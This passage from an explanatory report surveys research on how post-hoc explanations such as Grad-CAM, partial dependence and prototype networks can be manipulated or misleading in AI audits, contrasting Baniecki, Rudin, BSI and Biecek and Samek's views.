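| Original | 0.84 | 11% | 0.83 | 36% |
| Trained to point inside | 0.84 | 58% | 0.87 | 93% |
| Trained to point outside | 0.83 | 3% | 0.87 | 0% |

For the widened chest area, Grad-CAM had hit rates of 93% and 0% on two models with the same AUC. A test on only one model would suggest that Grad-CAM either works very well or fails completely, depending on the model.

A low hit rate may mean that the explanation correctly shows a model relying on the wrong part of the image. Models can also make good predictions from features that a radiologist wouldn't use. A high hit rate doesn't prove that the method is good either, because the developer may have trained the model to produce convincing explanations. These figures don't show whether the extra training changed where the model looks or only where Grad-CAM points. Heo and colleagues' earlier attack suggests that it could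 have changed only where Grad-CAM points.

Baniecki and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 12 combinations of three network types and four other explanation methods. In one combination, the two versions had almost the same AUC (0.724 and 0.723), but the share of the most important pixels that fell inside the outline differed by 24 percentage points. Networks first trained on other radiology images were more robust by this measure, but the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance by a second measure of agreement. The researchers trained each model only once, so the exact figures could vary.

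They conclude that such comparisons evaluate the model and the explanation method together. This can still be useful to a hospital, because a cancer prediction that seems to be based on the background of an image is worth investigating whether the problem is in the model or the explanation method.

For tabular data, researchers can test the method more directly by building a simple model whose correct explanation follows from its design, then checking whether the method recovers that explanation. But Baniecki and colleagues advise caution with synthetic data, because a neural network trained on it may not use the features that the data's creators made important.

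## What do Baniecki and other critics advise auditors to rely on?

Baniecki writes for researchers and for people who build or use models, not for auditors. Most of his recommendations are short passages near the end of technical papers, but some would be useful in an audit.

### Baniecki's recommendations

Baniecki and colleagues give the most practical advice in their 2022 paper on fooling partial dependence. They recommend the robustness check that produced their vulnerability scores, which searches for the reference data that moves the curve furthest. They advise running it several times because separate runs can produce opposite curves. Their code is public, and one version of the check works with any model the auditor can query.

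The check has no pass mark. It also doesn't penalise large changes to the data, so an auditor has to judge whether the altered records are plausible. Baniecki and colleagues leave adding such a penalty to future work. If the developer has already tampered with the data, the check may show that the plot is fragile, but it can't recover the original plot.

Baniecki and colleagues also advise against using partial dependence to explain very complex models. They don't give a threshold for complexity, and size alone isn't enough to judge by, because their large random forests had stable plots. They found that explanations were robust for "low-variance" models, which turn out much the same when trained on a different sample. To test whether a model is low-variance, an auditor would need to retrain it, which requires the training data.

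In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek propose open-source software that implements the known attacks and defences, because existing toolkits for responsible machine learning included no attacks on explanations or fairness metrics. They suggest modelling a benchmark on Safety Gym, a framework for testing whether AI systems explore safely while they learn. They would also like a record of harms and near harms from explanation methods, similar to the AI Incident Database, and suggest that certification schemes for AI systems could extend to explanations.

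| Advice | Mainly for | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat robustness checks | Users of partial dependence | Possible now, with access to the model and some data |
| Don't explain very complex models with partial dependence | Users of partial dependence | Possible now, but without a clear threshold |
| Evaluate explanations under adversarial conditions | Researchers and practitioners | Partly possible, using published attacks |
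| Build shared software and benchmarks | Researchers | Research goal |
| Develop fairness metrics that resist manipulation | Researchers | Research goal |
| Record real harms from explanations | The field as a whole | Auditors could contribute cases |
| Consider certifying explanation methods | Nobody in particular | Long-term proposal |

An auditor might also ask the developer for more explanations. The survey warns that too much information can overwhelm people, and that attackers could exploit this. But Baniecki's own study with Parzych and Biecek found that several complementary explanations improved people's decisions. Both could be true if the effect of extra explanations depends on whether the auditor or the developer chooses them, but neither paper tests this.

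### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models, whose own structure serves as the explanation, instead of black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she argues that explaining black boxes is likely to "perpetuate bad practices" and could cause catastrophic harm to society. She gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where interpretable models could replace black boxes.

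Part of her argument, quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), is that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so any simpler explanation must leave something out. That is true, but an auditor rarely needs the whole model. An auditor who wants to know whether sex affects the predictions needs only an explanation that answers that question. The danger is that the explanation omits the part that matters, as the flat partial dependence plot did for the same-sign model.

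An interpretable model removes much of this danger. Suppose a clinic gives patients two points for high blood pressure, one for being over 60 and one for a low maximum heart rate, and flags anyone with three or more. The auditor can see without reference data that the score doesn't use the patient's sex. The auditor still has to confirm that the clinic really uses this scoring system. The auditor also needs patient data to check whether it flags men and women at different rates, so fairness metrics can still be manipulated.

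The rule also has to be the one used to make the decisions. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek describes work by Aïvodji and colleagues, who produced lists of simple rules that looked fair while closely imitating unfair black boxes for predicting income and reoffending. A company could show an auditor such a list and keep using the black box.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. Some researchers claim to have built neural networks for images that are both interpretable and about as accurate as ordinary ones. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek tested whether people can interpret these networks.

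### A bird classifier that used cars

They examined prototype-based networks, which classify an image by comparing patches of it with stored examples, or prototypes. Such a network might identify a species because one patch of a photograph resembles a wing from the training data. Rudin helped develop this approach, co-authoring the papers on ProtoPNet, the original network of this kind, and ProtoViT, a 2024 successor that Baniecki and Biecek used for the bird experiment.

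They replaced ProtoViT's prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, and the network still recognised most of the birds. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs for three versions of the network. It also includes a test with prototypes from bird species that were not in the original dataset.

| Version | Original birds | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
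| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny (smallest) | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

For the most accurate version, car prototypes worked as well as prototypes from other birds. One network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight. The similarity score was 3.23 out of 4. Other matches seemed to depend on colour, such as those between blue parts of a bird and blue parts of a car.

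The network measures similarity between lists of numbers that it computes from the images, but people see only the images, so when two patches both show a wing, they can easily assume that the network compared wings. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. The car prototypes make it easy to see because nobody would expect a headlight to identify a seabird. They conclude that prototype-based networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They see no stronger guarantee of correctness that would justify preferring these networks to black boxes in high-stakes decisions, and they warn of a false sense of security. Their attack on a skin cancer classifier, whose explanation hid the trigger, supports this warning.

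The bird experiment is not a realistic fraud, because it requires full access to the model and an auditor who saw whole photographs of cars would become suspicious, although small patches might be harder to recognise. It also covers only one pair of subjects. The smallest version's accuracy fell by almost seven percentage points, so the choice of prototypes makes some difference. But the results show that high accuracy and plausible-looking matches do not establish that the explanation is correct.

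### Concept bottleneck models and small rule lists

Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. These models first predict named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predict the class using only those concept predictions. In the original design, people label the concepts in the training images.

The manipulation with cars doesn't work on these models because they have no stored image patches to replace. Baniecki and Biecek also expect hidden triggers to be easier to discover, since anyone can compare the named concepts with the image and notice, for example, that the model has detected black wings on a yellow bird. A fixed set of concepts should also give the model fewer misleading shortcuts to rely on, and any shortcut it did use would be named.

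Baniecki and Biecek did not test these arguments by attacking a concept bottleneck model, and they knew of no work on hidden triggers in one. They say that more sophisticated attacks might succeed, for example against newer versions in which software generates and labels the concepts. They also cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that the choice of dataset strongly affects concept-based explanations, a weakness that partial dependence and SHAP share.

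The bird experiment does not weaken Rudin's case for small rule lists or scoring systems. In the clinic's scoring system, the points are the calculation, so nobody can replace them with something meaningless and keep the same predictions, the way Baniecki and Biecek did with the prototypes.

Even a model of a type considered interpretable can be too large to understand, so an auditor should examine the particular model rather than rely on the label. Baniecki and Biecek compare prototype-based networks to linear models with too many coefficients and to deep decision trees, which are also hard to interpret. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) says that decision trees need a separate explanation unless they are small enough for people to understand.

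### Why simple models are easier to explain

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, support part of Rudin's argument with mathematics. They ask how much someone learns about a model from the explanation of a single prediction. Suppose an auditor knows that the model is a decision tree and knows its prediction for one patient. Many different trees would give that prediction, and a SHAP explanation rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if the remaining set of trees is less complex than before:

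Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

F_predict is the set of possible models that give this patient the same prediction. F_explain contains only those that also give the same explanation. Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random noise.

By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative when the tree may have any depth, because a deep tree can match the explanation for one patient and follow different rules for everyone else. They become informative when the tree must be shallow. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would lead to a different decision, become informative if there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can vary.

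Günther and colleagues propose that developers provide this missing information. Developers could do this by disclosing that a model is simple or robust, or by showing that an explanation holds for a whole region of similar cases. The researchers call current explanations of single predictions "meaningless" without such additions, and find it hard to imagine that these explanations would be appropriate under the AI Act. The legal conclusion is their opinion, and the theorems don't cover methods that describe a whole model, such as partial dependence. An auditor would also have to verify the developer's claim that the model is simple.

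*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues more broadly that approximating a complex model with a simpler one unavoidably makes explanations unstable, and that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none. This doesn't apply to every model, since SHAP recovers the coefficients of a linear model, and the partial dependence plots of linear models barely changed in Baniecki's experiments.

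The paper also argues that people can't use post-hoc explanations to contest a decision, because the explanations have no formal relationship to how the model reached it. Someone refused a loan would struggle to check the explanation they were given. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek describes experiments by Merrer and Trédan on a company that conceals its reasons by giving fair-looking explanations. A customer would need to make impractically many requests to detect the deception.

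### The German cybersecurity agency's warning

In a 2025 white paper on post-hoc explanations, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reached a sceptical conclusion about official assessments of AI products. In an adversarial context, the people involved may have conflicting interests, as the developer and the auditor of the heart-attack model do.

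BSI accepts that explanation methods are useful for research and for improving models, but considers it "questionable" whether they are secure and reliable enough for assessment procedures and digital consumer protection. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a short summary of the white paper, mentions that explanations can disagree and be manipulated, and that standardised methods are needed.

One of BSI's aims is to warn the experts on committees working out how to apply the AI Act. Baniecki and Biecek's survey did not address these experts. BSI also seems more sceptical than Baniecki and Biecek about using explanations in audits.

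People who test and certify products have similar doubts. Pachl, Langer and colleagues discuss the security problems of explanation methods in *A View on Vulnerabilites*. Two of the four researchers work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a German testing company. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), based on interviews with 15 experts on AI and certification, concludes that explanations can help developers find biases and failures, but will probably do little for certification, which requires comprehensive and correct information about a system. The study did not test explanations in a real certification.

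Auditors need not rely on explanations alone. According to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, BSI has published almost 100 criteria in ten areas, covering security, robustness and fairness as well as transparency.

Documentation can also reveal a problem that a check of one model and its data would miss. A team at DFKI, a German AI research centre, studied what it calls "X-hacking", in which a developer uses automated tools to train many models of similar quality, then picks the one with the most convenient explanation. The model, the data and the explanation are all genuine. According to the German science news service idw, the team recommends histograms of explanations and full documentation of how the developer built the model, both of which an auditor could request.

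### Using explanations to ask questions

Biecek has proposed a more positive role for explanations in a paper without Baniecki. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) divides the field into two cultures, RED and BLUE. According to *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), RED stands for research on data, exploring models and debugging them, while BLUE takes its letters from "responsible", "legal", "trust" and "ethical". BLUE concerns explanations for the people who use a model or are affected by it.

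Biecek and Samek write that RED methods "can and should be used for any type of model", especially in high-stakes decisions. Rudin would replace black boxes in those decisions with interpretable models, whereas Biecek and Samek would examine whatever model is in use. The two approaches are compatible because auditors can examine interpretable models too. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek treat prototypes as a useful tool for examining a network, but not as proof that its reasoning is sound.

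Audits don't belong clearly to either culture, because they serve a legal purpose but should involve critical questioning. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) assigns compliance officers and institutional auditors to RED, along with developers, and describes them all as internal actors. This is the paper's own interpretation of Biecek and Samek's division. An outside auditor who receives only a dataset and a few plots from the developer has much less opportunity to explore the model.

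Samek also gives perhaps the best reply to critics who would leave explanations out of audits. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Interview Wojciech Samek*, he points out that explanation methods exposed models that relied on irrelevant cues, which performance tests had missed. One model recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared in them. He is answering the common objection that testing an AI system's performance may be enough, since people take medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Samek and Schmid (2025), in *Nachvollziehbare KI*, include certifiers and auditors among the people whom explanations should serve.

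This defence doesn't require the explanation to be perfectly faithful. If an explanation highlights the watermark, an auditor can cover it and see whether the model still recognises the horse. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour, and the explanation only helps the auditor choose what to test. The same approach protects an honest developer from a false accusation. If a plot indicates that a heart-attack model uses sex, the auditor can change each patient's recorded sex and count how many predictions change.

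The defence is weaker when the explanation looks harmless. A manipulated explanation that hides the watermark gives the auditor no reason to cover it, just as the concealed plot in the heart-attack audit gave no reason to investigate sex. When the law or common sense already gives reason to suspect a feature, the auditor should test it directly, whatever the explanation shows.
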